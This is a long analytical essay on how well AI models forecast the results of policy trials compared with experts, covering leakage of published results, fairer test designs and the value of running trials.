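| $10, Ghana | +11.2 | −3.9 | +4.7 | −36.1 | −31.1 | +9.5 |

Some of these errors match common expectations. Three models greatly overestimated the effect of the arguments task, much as behavioural scientists overestimate the effects of nudges. Three of the four open models also predicted that vaccination would rise steeply with income and education, which looks like a stereotype and was largely untrue of the real participants. But three of the five models went against common expectations when they wrongly predicted that both Ghanaian payments would backfire, and hardly anyone expects a cash reward to cut vaccination by 39 points. The successes are also hard to interpret, because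 the training data for GPT-4o and Qwen3 32B may have included the published results.

The researchers then trained the four open models on a pilot made up of a fifth of each trial. The predictions became much more realistic, but mostly because the models copied the pilot, including its chance errors. In Sweden, the models' typical error on the treatment effects was 2.3 to 3.0 points, compared with 2.3 for a forecast that every treatment would have no effect. In Ghana, the models' typical error was 6 to 13 points, compared with 10 for the no-effect forecast. Chance alone could produce errors of up to 3.5 points in Sweden and 14 in Ghana, so the trials were too small to show whether the models had learned anything about the treatments.

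All five models are old or small by late-2026 standards, and they had to imitate one participant at a time. The study is a good reason to distrust simulated participants in a particular trial, but it is much weaker evidence about a current model that reads a full study plan and forecasts the effect directly, as GPT-6 Astra did for Vivalt.

### Forecasting without understanding

Even an accurate forecast may mislead people about how much a model understands. Steve Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology, cites a warning by the scholars Lisa Messeri and Molly Crockett that AI can create "illusions of understanding", because output that is useful and looks insightful leads people to overestimate how much anyone has understood. A model can always produce a fluent explanation for its forecast, even one that has little to do with why people behave as they do. Bickley gives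 the example of GPT-4, which could often predict which message would work better but predicted effects twice their actual size, so its forecasts didn't show whether the difference was large enough to matter.

Someone who understands why a subsidy increased the number of people with insurance in one place can judge whether it will do so elsewhere, under different circumstances. In EconCausal, Lee and colleagues used 415 pairs of related studies to test whether language models can make this kind of judgment. The models received the result of one study and predicted the result of the other. For example, they used the result of an insurance subsidy in rural China to predict the result of one in the United States.

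| Information given to the model | Results agree (291 pairs) | Results differ (124 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| Second setting only | 83% | 56% |
| Plus an unrelated finding | 79% | 52% |
| Plus the related finding | 88% | 44% |

The related finding helped when the two results agreed and hurt when they differed. An unrelated finding lowered accuracy by about 4 points in both cases, so the extra text alone does not explain the pattern. The models seem to have relied too much on the related result when it did not apply to the new setting. This is probably the best evidence for the critics' view, because the models had a description of the new setting and still did worse when given a real result from a different setting.

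Economists find this hard too. Three economists answered ten of these questions each. On the pairs with different results, they were right 47% of the time, compared with 36% for the commercial models on the same questions, but there were far too few answers to establish who is better. Across all the pairs with different results, Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 81% of the time and the smallest Qwen model 14%, so the weakness may shrink as models improve.

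The usual reply to the warning about understanding is Vivalt's argument that a forecast is useful if it improves on the guess officials would otherwise rely on. On this argument, people should judge a model by its record and ignore how convincing its explanations are. Even Bickley thinks forecasts could help researchers choose which versions of a message to test in a pilot.

I find no flaw in that argument for ordinary programmes, where the record is good.

 

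There is hardly any record of how well models forecast surprising results. Vivalt suggests running more trials on questions where the models' forecasts are uncertain, especially if the answer could change a policy. That would catch surprises to which a model gives a fair chance. It would not help with a programme like the daycare fine if the model confidently predicted the conventional result, because the narrow forecast interval would give that programme low priority for a trial.

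## How to test AI against experts on surprising results

A model's high score on a set of surprising findings is hard to interpret. The model may have read about the findings during training. If the set consists of results that the experts got wrong, almost any other forecaster will look better than the experts. A model that predicts surprises everywhere will also be right about some of them. No published study seems to rule out all of these explanations, so optimists and critics can each dismiss the other's evidence.

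### Results the model may have seen

Leakage, a model's exposure to a result that it is supposed to predict, does the most damage on surprising results. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, treat a leaky forecast as a mixture:

> forecast = (1 − w) × honest forecast + w × actual result

The weight w is 0 if the model has absorbed nothing about the result and 1 if it remembers the result perfectly. The remaining error is 1 − w times the honest error, so the squared error falls by:

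> honest squared error × w(2 − w)

A model that half remembers a result gets three quarters of the benefit of full recall. Zhang and Stadie work with yes-or-no events, but the algebra is the same for any squared error. Suppose that without any memory of the Mozambican HIV result, a model would have missed it by 0.18 SD, as the experts did. If it half remembers the result, it misses by 0.09 SD, and its squared error drops from 0.032 to 0.008. On an ordinary trial that the model would otherwise have missed by 0.02 SD, the reduction is 81 times smaller. A leak would therefore hardly improve the model's score on ordinary trials, but could be mistaken for insight on surprising ones.

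Zhang and Stadie tested the formula by deliberately leaking outcomes to a model. They trained two copies of an open model on the same text, including news-style documents about forecasting questions, but blanked out the outcomes in one copy's documents. At the heaviest dose of these documents, seeing the outcomes improved squared error by 0.010 on the easiest fifth of the questions and 0.128 on the hardest fifth. The formula correctly predicted a larger gain on harder questions, but it overestimated the gain on the hardest ones.

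The simplest safeguard against memorized results is to split the studies by date. Hewitt and colleagues did this with GPT-4's forecasts of survey experiments. The forecasts correlated with the actual results at 0.90 for unpublished studies and 0.74 for published ones. If GPT-4 had relied on memorized results, it should have done better on the published studies.

The comparison between the published and unpublished experiments is less informative than it looks. Zhang and Stadie scored five leading models only on events after their training cutoffs, so the models could not have memorised any outcome. Four of the five still did better on the older of these events, which an auditor would normally take as a sign of leakage. Models have more information about the months just before their cutoff, and this information becomes outdated over time. Such effects can look like leakage or hide it. The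 two sets of experiments may also have differed in how hard they were to predict. GPT-4's 0.90 on the unpublished experiments is reassuring on its own, since those results were probably not in its training data. However, the 0.90 is an average over all the unpublished experiments, and nobody has reported how GPT-4 did on the surprising ones.

### Screening the papers

To screen her papers, Vivalt began with those that first appeared after a model's cutoff. She then searched companion papers, conference programmes, seminar abstracts, authors' web pages and the press for earlier disclosures of particular results. Finally, she asked the models to report any result they recalled while forecasting.

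The second stage found leaks that checking publication dates would have missed. Seminar or conference abstracts had already disclosed some of the findings from three experiments, and presentation slides and an earlier programme report had done the same for two others. In one case, an author had described a finding to the press without naming the experiment. Vivalt dropped the whole paper whenever any of its results might have been disclosed.

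The third stage is the weakest. In *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested models on American facts tied to specific dates, such as monthly inflation, share prices and interest-rate decisions. The models chose among a few possible values and, in a separate question, reported whether they knew the value or were guessing. GPT-5 chose correctly 76% of the time, compared with about 27% for guessing, but reported knowing only 38% of the facts. It was right on 61% of the facts it reported not knowing. For example, it reported not knowing Intel's share price at the end of January 2021, then chose the exact figure of $55.51.

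A model's denial that it recalls a result is still some evidence that it doesn't, because GPT-5 was right 95% of the time on the facts it claimed to know. In Vivalt's study, models reported recalling results from some of the papers she had excluded, but from none of the 39 she had kept. However, a model may fail to report a result it only partly remembers, and partial recall gives most of the benefit of full recall.

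The evidence for the first stage is better. Qian and colleagues found that GPT-5's knowledge ended in the third quarter of 2024, as its developer had stated, and that stated cutoffs were generally cautious. Zhang and Stadie compared GPT-5.5 with older models from the same family, whose forecasts were made before the events. GPT-5.5's advantage fell abruptly at its stated cutoff of December 2025, which suggests that it had learned some outcomes from before that date and that the stated cutoff is about right. Vivalt used GPT-5.5 only on papers from January 2026 onwards.

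As a further check, Vivalt removed up to half of the papers, one at a time, starting with those each model had forecast best. The models still predicted better than the average effect in the remaining papers. If her main result had depended on a few leaked papers, the models should have lost this advantage.

The same check would not work for surprising results. If a model correctly forecasts a result that nobody expected, its small error is both the success that the test is meant to detect and a possible sign of leakage. Removing that forecast would remove the evidence of success. The check would also miss partial leaks. For example, a model that would have missed by 0.30 SD without leakage might miss by 0.15 SD with a partial leak. Its squared error of 0.0225 is close to GPT-6 Astra's average, so the paper would not be among the best forecasts.

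### Telling a model to forget

Researchers who want to use older results sometimes tell the model to ignore everything after a certain date. *Fake Date Tests* (Eliseev and Seleznev, 2026) describes a way to check whether the model obeys. In one version of the prompt, today is May 15, 2005, and the model must forecast the American central bank's interest rate a year ahead. The prompt gives current growth, inflation and interest rates, and forbids any other knowledge from after May 2002. The second version keeps the numbers and the restriction but changes today's date to February 2030. A model that obeys the restriction has the same information both times, so its forecasts should have the same average and spread.

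Eliseev and Seleznev collected 100 forecasts with each version for 80 starting dates, and did the same for inflation and growth. All three open models they tried (Kimi-K2, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V3.1) failed because the real date changed their forecasts. Qian and colleagues found much the same with GPT-5. When told to answer as of a past date, GPT-5 presented the outcome as already known in 1% of its answers, down from 39%. Its accuracy only fell from 76% to 75%, so the instruction had made recalled facts look like predictions.

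The fake-date test could be adapted to trials by giving a model the plan of a published trial twice, once with the true date and once with an invented one. If the forecast with the true date were consistently closer to the result, the model would probably be remembering something. But Eliseev and Seleznev warn that neither outcome is conclusive, because a model may react to dates for harmless reasons, or may use knowledge of the result equally with both dates and so pass. The test can therefore give grounds for rejecting an old trial, but it can't show that the model doesn't know the trial's result.

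### Famous findings and leading questions

A benchmark of famous findings can't show whether a model predicted a result or remembered it. One such benchmark uses cases published between 1990 and 2020, deliberately chosen to be prominent enough to appear in the models' training data. The models could not read files during the test, which stopped them from looking up answers but not from remembering them. A model that correctly says daycare fines increased lateness may have worked this out or may have seen the paper in training. A model that answers incorrectly may have reasoned badly or may simply not have remembered the study.

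Citation counts did not predict accuracy, and He concludes from this that familiarity doesn't matter. But the test had little chance of finding a relationship, because it used only 40 cases, all chosen for being well known. The benchmark measures some mixture of recall and reasoning. That may be fine for judging a model that officials will ask about known policies, but not for judging how it would do on a new policy.

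The choice of questions can also give away answers. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) points out that people who write questions about the past already know what happened. A company that has closed gets little press afterwards, so someone writing questions from later news will tend to leave it out, and most of the companies they ask about will have survived. Paleka, Goel and colleagues recommend using only questions that could have been settled whatever the outcome.

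Trials have a similar problem. If researchers report a subgroup only when its result is interesting, anyone asked about that subgroup can infer that the result was interesting, which is a clue to the answer. Vivalt took her questions from plans written in advance, but she could keep only those that a published number answered. The clue is even stronger in a collection of surprising findings, because a model that recognised what kind of test it was taking could do well by always contradicting common sense. Ordinary trials therefore have to be mixed in.

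### Why experts' misses make an unfair test

Even with no leakage, it would be unfair to the experts to test a model on the lost wallets, the programmers and other well-known expert misses. Those cases are selected because experts did badly on them, so a model that is only as good as the experts overall would usually do better on them.

The size of the bias is easy to derive. Suppose that the experts' pooled forecast and the AI are equally accurate. Both have errors that average zero, are roughly bell-shaped and have a typical (root mean squared) size of σ, and the correlation between their errors is r. On trials where the experts missed by m, the AI's expected miss is only r × m. Its errors still vary around that value, with a variance of σ²(1 − r²), so its typical error on these trials is:

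> √(r²m² + σ²(1 − r²))

Suppose the AI and the experts both have a typical error of 0.10 SD, and their errors have a correlation of 0.5. On trials where the experts missed by 0.20 SD, the AI's expected miss is 0.10 SD and its typical error is about 0.13 SD. A newspaper could truthfully report that the AI's error was a third smaller than the experts' on the results that surprised them, although neither forecaster is better overall. A correlation of 0.5 is realistic, since the figures for GPT-4 and lay forecasters implied one of about 0.4.

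The AI could even be much worse than the experts. If its typical error across all trials were 0.15 SD, compared with 0.10 SD for the experts, its typical error on the trials the experts missed would be 0.198 SD, and the two would look equally good on those trials. The bias also works in reverse. If a critic collects an AI's worst forecasts and then asks economists about the same trials, the economists will do better.

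An evaluator could in principle correct for this. If the numbers above were right, an AI no better than the experts would have 44% of their squared error on these trials, so only a score well below that would be impressive. But calculating that threshold requires σ and r, and estimating them requires forecasts for all the other trials too. If those forecasts are available, it is better not to select trials by the experts' errors at all.

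### Scoring the disagreements

A fair test selects trials using something both sides recorded before the result was known, and the natural choice is the gap between their forecasts. Suppose the experts forecast 0.25 SD and the AI forecasts 0.05 SD. The midpoint is 0.15 SD, so the AI wins if the result is below that and the experts win if it is above. If the two are equally accurate and make the same kinds of errors, each should win half the time. If one side wins a clear majority, that is evidence that it forecasts better where they differ.

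Trials where the two forecasts disagree are also the right ones to look at, because the result is bound to surprise at least one forecaster. If the forecasts are 0.20 SD apart, at least one must be off by 0.10 SD or more.

An AI could win many of these contests without understanding the programmes. Experts usually overestimate effects, so halving their forecasts would often bring them closer to the actual results, as it would have in Mozambique. To guard against this, the experts' side should use the weighted and shrunken forecasts that DellaVigna and Vivalt recommend. The halving rule should also compete as a separate entrant. If it wins as often as the AI does, the AI has shown no skill beyond correcting for experts' optimism.

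The disagreement test leaves out trials on which the AI and the experts agree and are both wrong, and the critics expect many of these. An AI that disagreed with the experts only twice in a hundred trials, and was closer to the actual result both times, would get a perfect score but be almost useless as a source of warnings.

### False alarms

Researchers have to count every trial, including those with no surprise, to find out how useful the AI's warnings are. For example, 10 of 100 trials might surprise the experts, while the AI warns of a surprise in 15.

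| | Experts surprised | Experts not surprised | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI warned | 6 | 9 | 15 |
| AI did not warn | 4 | 81 | 85 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

Six of the AI's 15 warnings are right (40%), and they catch six of the ten surprises (60%). If it had picked 15 trials at random, it would have caught one or two. This would be an impressive record, but it doesn't show up in the share of correct calls. The AI is right about 87 trials (6 it warned about and 81 it didn't), while a forecaster who never warned of anything would be right about 90. The share of warnings that are right and the share of surprises caught each mean little without the other, since a forecaster who warned about every trial would catch all ten surprises, but only 10% of its warnings would be right.

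The test has to define "surprise" and "warning" before the results come in. For example, a result could count as a surprise if it is more than 0.20 SD from the experts' forecast, and the AI's forecast could count as a warning if it is also more than 0.20 SD from the experts'. Direction should matter too. If the experts forecast +0.10 SD, the AI forecasts +0.40 and the trial finds −0.20, the AI warned of a surprise but got its direction wrong. An official who acted on that warning would have done worse than one who listened to the experts.

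An AI can also give a softer warning by stating a wide prediction interval. Vivalt's newer models had well-calibrated intervals for economic trials, but this may not hold in other fields. *Does Your Trial Simulator Know What the Drug Does?* (2026) tested prediction intervals on 7,207 registered medical trials. Intervals that should have contained 90% of the results contained only 58% to 70%. Any test should therefore check the intervals separately in each field.

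Ten surprising results are too few for a firm conclusion. An AI that catches six of ten could have a true catch rate anywhere from about 26% to 88%.

### Surprises nobody could have predicted

Some surprising results are due to chance. Vivalt subtracted 0.0091 from Astra's mean squared error to remove the part caused by chance in the trials. Even a perfect forecaster of the true effects would have had that much error, equivalent to a typical miss of about 0.095 SD.

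If every result had that much normally distributed noise, even a perfect forecaster would miss by more than 0.20 SD in three or four trials out of a hundred. If noise caused three or four of the ten surprises in the example, a forecaster could catch more than six or seven only by luck, so the six that the AI caught would be close to the limit.

Chance also adds the same error to both forecasts, so the AI's errors and the experts' errors will be correlated even if they share nothing else. For two forecasters as accurate as Astra, this noise alone would produce a correlation of about 0.4.

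When two forecasts disagree, chance error in the trial can make the less accurate one look better. If one forecast is exactly right and the other differs from it by twice the trial's standard error (the typical size of its chance error), the right forecast will be nearer to the result about 84% of the time. If the gap is only one standard error, this falls to 69%. Small disagreements in small trials are therefore not worth scoring. For a trial that assigns N people individually, half of them to the treatment, the standard error is roughly 2/√N in SD units. To reach the 84% figure, such a trial needs about 400 people for a gap of 0.20 SD and about 1,600 for a gap of 0.10 SD. Trials that assign whole villages or schools usually need more.

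In large trials, researchers could also split the participants at random into two halves, using one half to decide whether the result was surprising and the other to score the forecasts. A surprise that arose by chance in the first half would mostly disappear in the second. The drawback is that each half would give a noisier estimate than the full trial.

### A study that could decide the question

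A study that avoided all these problems might work as follows:

1. Researchers who are about to run a trial register one main outcome and promise to report it whatever it shows. The trial is large enough for a standard error of 0.05 SD or less.
2. Before anyone has seen the results, about ten experts and several AI models read the same plan and forecast the effect, each with an 80% interval. An independent body stores the forecasts.
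3. When the trial reports, that body scores every disagreement of more than 0.10 SD and counts the warnings and surprises across all the trials.
4. The halving rule and a forecast of zero go through the same scoring.

If the experts and models forecast before the results exist, the results can't leak to the models. The models can then be allowed to search the web like any human adviser, whereas Vivalt had to forbid it. The experts should have everything that the models have, including any pilot results. One trial in Vivalt's sample tested for racial discrimination in nursing-home admissions, and its plan reported gaps of 11 to 20 percentage points from a pilot. A human forecaster without those numbers would have been at a disadvantage. The experts should also forecast without a chatbot, because using one would pull their forecasts towards the AI's and leave fewer disagreements to score.

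The number of trials needed depends on how much better one side is. The table shows how many trials would give an 80% chance of detecting the AI's advantage at the usual 5% significance level, again assuming that the experts' typical miss is 0.10 SD and that the errors have a correlation of 0.5.

| AI's squared error compared with the experts' | Trials with a gap over 0.10 SD | Share of those where the AI is nearer | Disagreements needed | Trials needed |
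|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 26% | 74% | About 32 | About 120 |
| Three quarters | 29% | 60% | About 180 | About 630 |

These figures are rough because real errors don't follow a bell curve. Most are small and a few are very large, which changes how often the forecasts will be far apart. Measuring the catch rate to within 15 percentage points would require about 40 surprises, which means 400 trials if one in ten surprises the experts. A sensible target is therefore around 120 trials to find out whether the AI is much better where it and the experts disagree, and 400 to estimate what share of surprises it catches.

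Each trial should count only once. Predictions about outcomes from the same trial tend to be right or wrong together, so Vivalt's 862 questions from 21 papers provide far less evidence than 862 independent questions would.

Finding enough trials should be harder than recruiting experts. Ten forecasts for each of 400 trials makes 4,000, less than a tenth of the number that the first 100 projects on the Social Science Prediction Platform attracted. But those projects took five years to accumulate, and DellaVigna and Vivalt had results for only 66 of them. Vivalt found 39 suitable papers from most of 2026. At that pace, collecting 400 trials would take most of a decade, unless registries made forecasting a routine part of registration. AI developers would replace their models many times in the meantime, so the study would have to use the best models available for each trial. It would therefore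 compare experts with AI in general rather than with any particular model.

No study of this kind seems to have been published or announced. The comparison by Lippert and colleagues is one of the closest precedents, but it covered only one experiment. *Large Language Models Can Predict the Results of Social Science Experiments* (Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), the final version of the GPT-4 study, compared the model with pooled experts on 15 megastudies. That team or another could use those data to count how often each was closer to the result when the two disagreed. This would cost almost nothing, but it would test only an old model.

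The Social Science Prediction Platform could supply newer test material. Its *Archive* lists surveys on subjects from job-loss insurance in Ethiopia to boarding schools in France, with experts' forecasts already on record. Two of the surveys concern HIV medication in Mozambique, and Vivalt's sample includes a 2026 paper on HIV medication by Dean Yang and coauthors. If the surveys and the paper cover the same trial, that trial already has both expert and AI forecasts.

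A first test could use the 34 projects that had no results when DellaVigna and Vivalt analysed the first 100. Researchers could give current models the same survey text that the experts saw, for any project whose results are still unpublished or came out after the models' training cutoffs. If all 34 qualified, they would produce about nine disagreements at the rates in the table. The AI would have to be closer than the experts in at least eight of them to rule out chance at the usual significance level.

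## Relying on AI forecasts for policy, or running the trial

Economists came to insist on trials because other methods had misled them. Researchers used to estimate how a job-training course affected earnings by comparing people who enrolled with similar people who didn't. From the 1980s on, they checked such estimates against randomized trials and found that the two often disagreed. *Experimentally Validated Digital Twins* (Chetty, Fogel and colleagues, 2026) traces the present preference for experiments to this work. The comparisons had looked sensible to the researchers who made them until trials exposed the errors. People who think surprising results have to be measured expect the same problem with AI forecasts. They expect most forecasts to be about right, but think no one will be able to tell which are badly wrong without a trial.

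### How far results carry over

A programme can also have different effects in different places, so even a forecaster who knows every past trial may be wrong about the next one. Vivalt (2020), in *How Much Can We Generalize From Impact Evaluations?*, measured this variation in the collection of development studies that she later used as a benchmark for language models. According to *Generalisability*, a chapter in an online guide to trial design, she found that one study's result predicts the direction of a similar study's result only 61% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss, and that a prediction of the size of the similar study's result is likely to be wrong by about 249%.

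Results carry over much better for some programmes than for others. Vivalt (2019), in slides with the same title and slightly different early figures, lists only three effects whose direction a similar study gets right at least 90% of the time: bed nets on malaria, conditional cash transfers on school enrolment, and text-message reminders on attendance. For microfinance and financial-literacy training, the figure was barely above 50% for most outcomes. Chance error in the studies made up only 9% of the variation, so most of it reflects real differences between programmes, people and methods.

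Programmes tend to have smaller effects when governments run them. In the 2019 slides, government programmes had effects roughly 0.06 SD smaller than those run by academics or charities, a gap half the size of the collection's average effect of 0.12 SD. *Generalisability* cites a comparison in which the average effect of a nudge was about six times as large in academic journals as in trials by two American nudge units, mostly because the journals had selectively published successes. A model trained on journal articles could easily give an official similarly exaggerated forecasts.

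All this variation counts against trials from elsewhere at least as much as it counts against forecasts. An official who borrows a result from another country is also making a forecast. In Vivalt's later study, language models given detailed plans had much smaller errors than an average of similar trials, although the two methods were tested on different sets of studies. Even a trial in the same country may not be enough. In a comment on the forum discussion *Do Prof Eva Vivalt's results show 'evidence-based' development isn't all it's cut out to be?*, Vivalt writes that geography explains little of the variation in her data, and that a result from Kenya does not generalize very well even to Kenya. The case for running a trial is therefore strongest when it tests the programme itself, run by the people who would run it afterwards.

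Local facts can help a forecaster somewhat. The IGC, a research centre on growth in developing countries, describes a study of about 160 natural experiments on whether parents have a third child. The effects ranged from slightly negative to an increase of 15%. Adjusting for factors such as mothers' education and national income brought the average prediction error close to zero. The overestimates and underestimates nearly cancelled out, but individual predictions may still have been far off.

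A trial is most valuable when its result is surprising. If everyone expects a programme to work and the trial confirms it, officials do what they would have done anyway. But if the trial shows that the programme does harm, they can avoid both the harm and the whole cost of the programme.

### What officials would otherwise rely on

The usual reply is that officials make most decisions without a trial. Chetty and colleagues note that researchers have run trials of fewer than 1% of the roughly 5,000 job-training programmes in the United States. Without a trial, an AI forecast only has to be better than the official's own guess.

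AI forecasts may not have to be very good to improve on the way policy is made now. In *How AI can transform policymaking*, Laura Gilbert (2026) writes that while working in the British government she more than once watched "four blokes from the same school" make policy overnight in Downing Street, over pizza and beer. Her main example is a £3.7 billion reform of probation that the Ministry of Justice launched in 2014 without a pilot. The ministry paid private companies by results, although data on reoffending take two years to arrive and nobody could attribute them to a particular company. It had forecast £10.4 billion in economic benefits. The share of offenders who reoffended fell slightly, but the number of new offences per reoffender rose by 22%, and ending the contracts early cost a further £467 million.

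Gilbert calls the failure predictable, and although that is easier to say in hindsight, probation staff had objected at the time. A better forecast would therefore have helped only if ministers had been willing to act on it. A proper pilot would have needed more than two years to measure reoffending, which was presumably longer than ministers wanted to wait.

Other decisions are too small to justify a trial. In 2022 the same ministry told prison staff in England and Wales to stop calling prisoners "residents". Gilbert found no clean causal study of whether the word affects reoffending, and nobody is likely to pay for one. A model could forecast the effect in minutes. The forecast might be poor, and without a study nobody could check it, but the same is true of the ministry's own view.

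Officials' guesses are also too confident. In *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, Vivalt and Coville (2023) asked 400 officials, aid-agency staff and researchers, mostly at workshops and offices of two development banks, to assign probabilities to the possible effects of development programmes. The officials expected larger effects than the researchers and were more certain, even though they knew less about the programmes.

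### A worked decision

Suppose an official has to decide whether to launch a programme that breaks even at an effect of 0.04 SD. A model forecasts 0.05 SD, with an 80% interval from −0.03 to 0.13. Each 0.01 SD is worth $1 million across everyone the programme would reach.

If the uncertainty is bell-shaped, the interval implies a spread (standard deviation) of about 0.062 SD and about a 44% chance that the programme's effect is below 0.04 SD. Based on the forecast alone, the official should launch, for an expected gain of 0.01 SD, or $1 million. But if the effect is below 0.04 SD, the average shortfall is 0.046 SD. Knowing the true effect beforehand would let the official avoid that loss, for an expected benefit of 0.44 × 0.046, or about 0.02 SD. Perfect information is therefore worth about $2 million, which is the most that any trial of this programme could be worth.

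A real trial gives less than perfect information because its result includes chance error. The same formula covers both cases:

> value = s × [φ(z) − z × (1 − Φ(z))], where z = (forecast − break-even) / s

φ(z) is the height of the standard bell curve at z, and Φ(z) is the area to the left of z. For perfect information, s is the spread of the forecast, 0.062. For a trial with standard error SE, s is the typical distance by which the result should move the forecast, 0.062² / √(0.062² + SE²).

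| People in the trial | Standard error | Value of the result |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.20 SD | $0.35 million |
| 400 | 0.10 SD | $0.9 million |
| 1,600 | 0.05 SD | $1.5 million |
| 6,400 | 0.025 SD | $1.8 million |
| Perfect information | 0 | $2.0 million |

If surveys and staff cost, say, $300 per participant, the trial with 1,600 people costs $480,000 and leaves a net gain of about $1 million. The trial with 6,400 people costs $1.9 million, slightly more than it is worth.

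If the programme would have run for ten years and the trial takes two of them, waiting for the result lowers the value of the 1,600-person trial from $1.5 million to about $1 million, before subtracting the trial's cost. The trial sites may also be unlike the rest of the country. If the national effect typically differs from the effect at the trial sites by 0.05 SD, the value falls further, to $0.8 million, and recruiting more people at the same sites would not remove this error. The trial is still worth about $0.3 million more than it costs.

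The official should also check whether the interval describes the true effect or the reported result, which includes the trial's chance error. Vivalt asked her models for a range that would contain the reported result. If the spread in the example already includes 0.05 SD of chance error, the true effect is less uncertain than it looks, and perfect information is worth only about $1 million.

A higher forecast would weaken the case for a trial. If the model had forecast 0.15 SD with an interval of the same width, the chance of falling short would be only 4%, and perfect information would be worth about $0.1 million. This is why Vivalt advises concentrating research where forecasts are uncertain.

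But that answer depends heavily on the tails of the forecast distribution. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the programme backfires, as the daycare fine did, with a true effect of −0.20 SD that the model's forecast misses entirely. Launching it would then fall 0.24 SD short of breaking even, so avoiding that outcome is worth 0.05 × 0.24, or 0.012 SD. This raises the value of perfect information to about $1.3 million, thirteen times the earlier figure. A trial of only 400 people would detect the reversal almost nine times out of ten, because an effect of −0.20 is so far from the forecast. A fairly cheap trial is therefore enough to guard against a large surprise, even though it couldn't distinguish an effect of 0.04 from one of 0.05.

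People who disagree about whether to rely on forecasts are largely disagreeing about that 5%. Good coverage of 80% intervals doesn't settle the matter, but Vivalt's breakdown by paper gives a rough idea. In 16 of 193 pairings of a model with a paper, or about one in twelve, the typical miss was more than 0.3 SD. Some of those misses may have been benefits larger than the model expected, which would do no harm in this example.

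### What a forecast is worth in participants

*How Well Do LLMs Predict Human Behavior?* (Gao, Han and Liang, 2026) proposes a measure of a language model's knowledge that an official could weigh against the cost of collecting data. The measure, called equivalent sample size, is the amount of real data an ordinary statistical method must be trained on to predict as accurately as the language model.

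In a test on a long-running American household survey, GPT-4 read a short description of each person and predicted whether they owned a home, drank or smoked, and what they earned per hour. A method trained on real observations would have needed at least 590 of them to match GPT-4 on homeownership, at least 41 on drinking and at least 17 on wages. On smoking, a single observation may have been enough, even though GPT-4's error rate was almost the same as for homeownership (23% and 24%). This is presumably because most people don't smoke, so a method that always answers "non-smoker" is already hard to beat.

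Gao and colleagues define a version for treatment effects but do not apply it. A rough substitute can be calculated from the figures for GPT-6 Astra, whose mean squared error was 0.0145, excluding the trials' chance error. A trial that assigns N people individually has a squared standard error of about 4/N, so a trial with the same error would need about 275 people. At $300 each, that trial would cost about $80,000, while the forecast costs almost nothing. By the same calculation, always predicting zero is as accurate as a trial of about 105 people, because most effects are small.

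The comparison with a trial of 275 people is fair only on average. A trial's chance error is about equally large whether or not its result is surprising. If critics are right that a model's errors are tiny on ordinary programmes and huge on surprising ones, its forecast could be as accurate as a trial of thousands of people for one programme and a trial of only a few for the next.

An official choosing among programmes can also use forecasts, but the best choice depends on whether a trial will follow. Suppose a rival to the programme in the example also breaks even at 0.04 SD but has a forecast of 0.03 and an interval from −0.15 to 0.21. An official who has to launch one of them without a trial should choose the first, because the rival loses $1 million on average. If the official can run a perfect trial first and launch only if the result is good, the first programme is worth $3.0 million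 and the rival $5.1 million. The rival's downside then matters much less, because the official would drop it after a bad result.

The two rules often pick different programmes. When Vivalt ranked her questions by average forecast and then by the top of the 80% interval, between 21% and 40% of the top tenth changed, depending on the model and the set of papers. She warns that a high upper end may partly reflect a small, noisy trial, so ranking by it could also favour programmes that merely looked hard to measure.

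### What people do with a forecast

Even a good forecast helps only if people give it the right weight. After the two university groups had forecast the results of the anger experiment unaided, Lippert and colleagues let them revise their answers. One group could question a chatbot based on GPT-4, and the other could search the internet but not use AI. The chatbot group's median squared error fell from 0.27 to 0.23, and the internet group's fell from 0.30 to 0.28. The internet group's improvement could be due to chance, and so could the difference between the two groups' improvements.

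Participants who talked to the chatbot cut their error by about 15%. Copying one of GPT-4's own answers, which had a median squared error of 0.09, would typically have cut it by two thirds. Perhaps participants asked poor questions, or trusted themselves more than they should have. Officials who are more confident than researchers may well make the same mistakes. They can also bias a forecast by mentioning a consensus in their question, since models tend to repeat it.

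Vivalt and Coville tested how people weigh new evidence. Statistical theory gives a rule for it:

> new estimate = old estimate + k × (evidence − old estimate)

The weight k is the variance of the old belief divided by the sum of the variances of the old belief and the evidence. An official who starts from the forecast in the worked example should move 61% of the way towards the result of a trial with 1,600 people, but only 9% of the way towards the result of one with 100.

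The participants first gave their expectations for a hypothetical programme. They then saw two invented results, on average either better or worse than they had expected, with a wide margin of error, a narrow one or none. They revised their expectations more after good results than after bad ones, and the width of the margin affected them less than it should have. Together, these biases could lead someone to expect an effect almost 10% larger than the rule implies, with an interval 31% too narrow. Researchers were about as biased as officials.

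One finding is that people took better account of precision when they saw a sample size instead of the equivalent margin of error. An official might therefore make better use of "this forecast is about as informative as a trial of 275 people" than of an 80% interval, though nobody seems to have tested this on AI forecasts.

Officials want evidence, but they don't always prefer the kind that predicts best. Hjort et al., in *How Research Affects Policy*, studied 764 Brazilian municipal officials, mostly mayors, and found that they were willing to pay for evaluation results. Vivalt, Coville and KC (2024), in *Local Knowledge, Formal Evidence, and Policy Decisions*, had officials choose between hypothetical programmes that would raise school enrolment. Officials would accept an effect 6.4 percentage points smaller in exchange for an evaluation from their own country, and 5.4 points smaller for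 a local expert's recommendation. Most real programmes have effects smaller than 5.4 points. Given how little geography explained in Vivalt's data, officials may be giving far too much weight to local evidence. Nakajima (2021) found that American education officials also preferred studies from places like their own, but had no preference between experiments and observational studies, so they may not prefer a trial to a forecast either.

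The danger of shared errors grows with the number of officials who use the same model. Suppose 20 cities are considering the same programme, and each asks an adviser with a 30% chance of being wrong. If the advisers err independently, about six cities will choose wrongly, and comparing them with the others may reveal the mistake. If all 20 advisers consult one model with the same error rate, there is a 30% chance that every city chooses wrongly, leaving none to compare them with. Using several models would help less than it seems to, because models from different companies give similar answers to policy questions. A national government could guard against shared errors by drawing lots to decide which cities start first, which would also give it a trial.

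In *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, economist and journalist Tim Harford (2026) argues that part of a forecast's value is the thinking people do to produce it. People who leave the forecast to AI miss that thinking, much as someone does who has a chatbot write their essay. He is also uneasy about accurate forecasts coming from systems controlled by the world's most powerful companies. The loss of thinking matters less where people did little of it, as in Gilbert's overnight meetings, than in a department that would otherwise have spent months consulting the people who have to deliver the policy.

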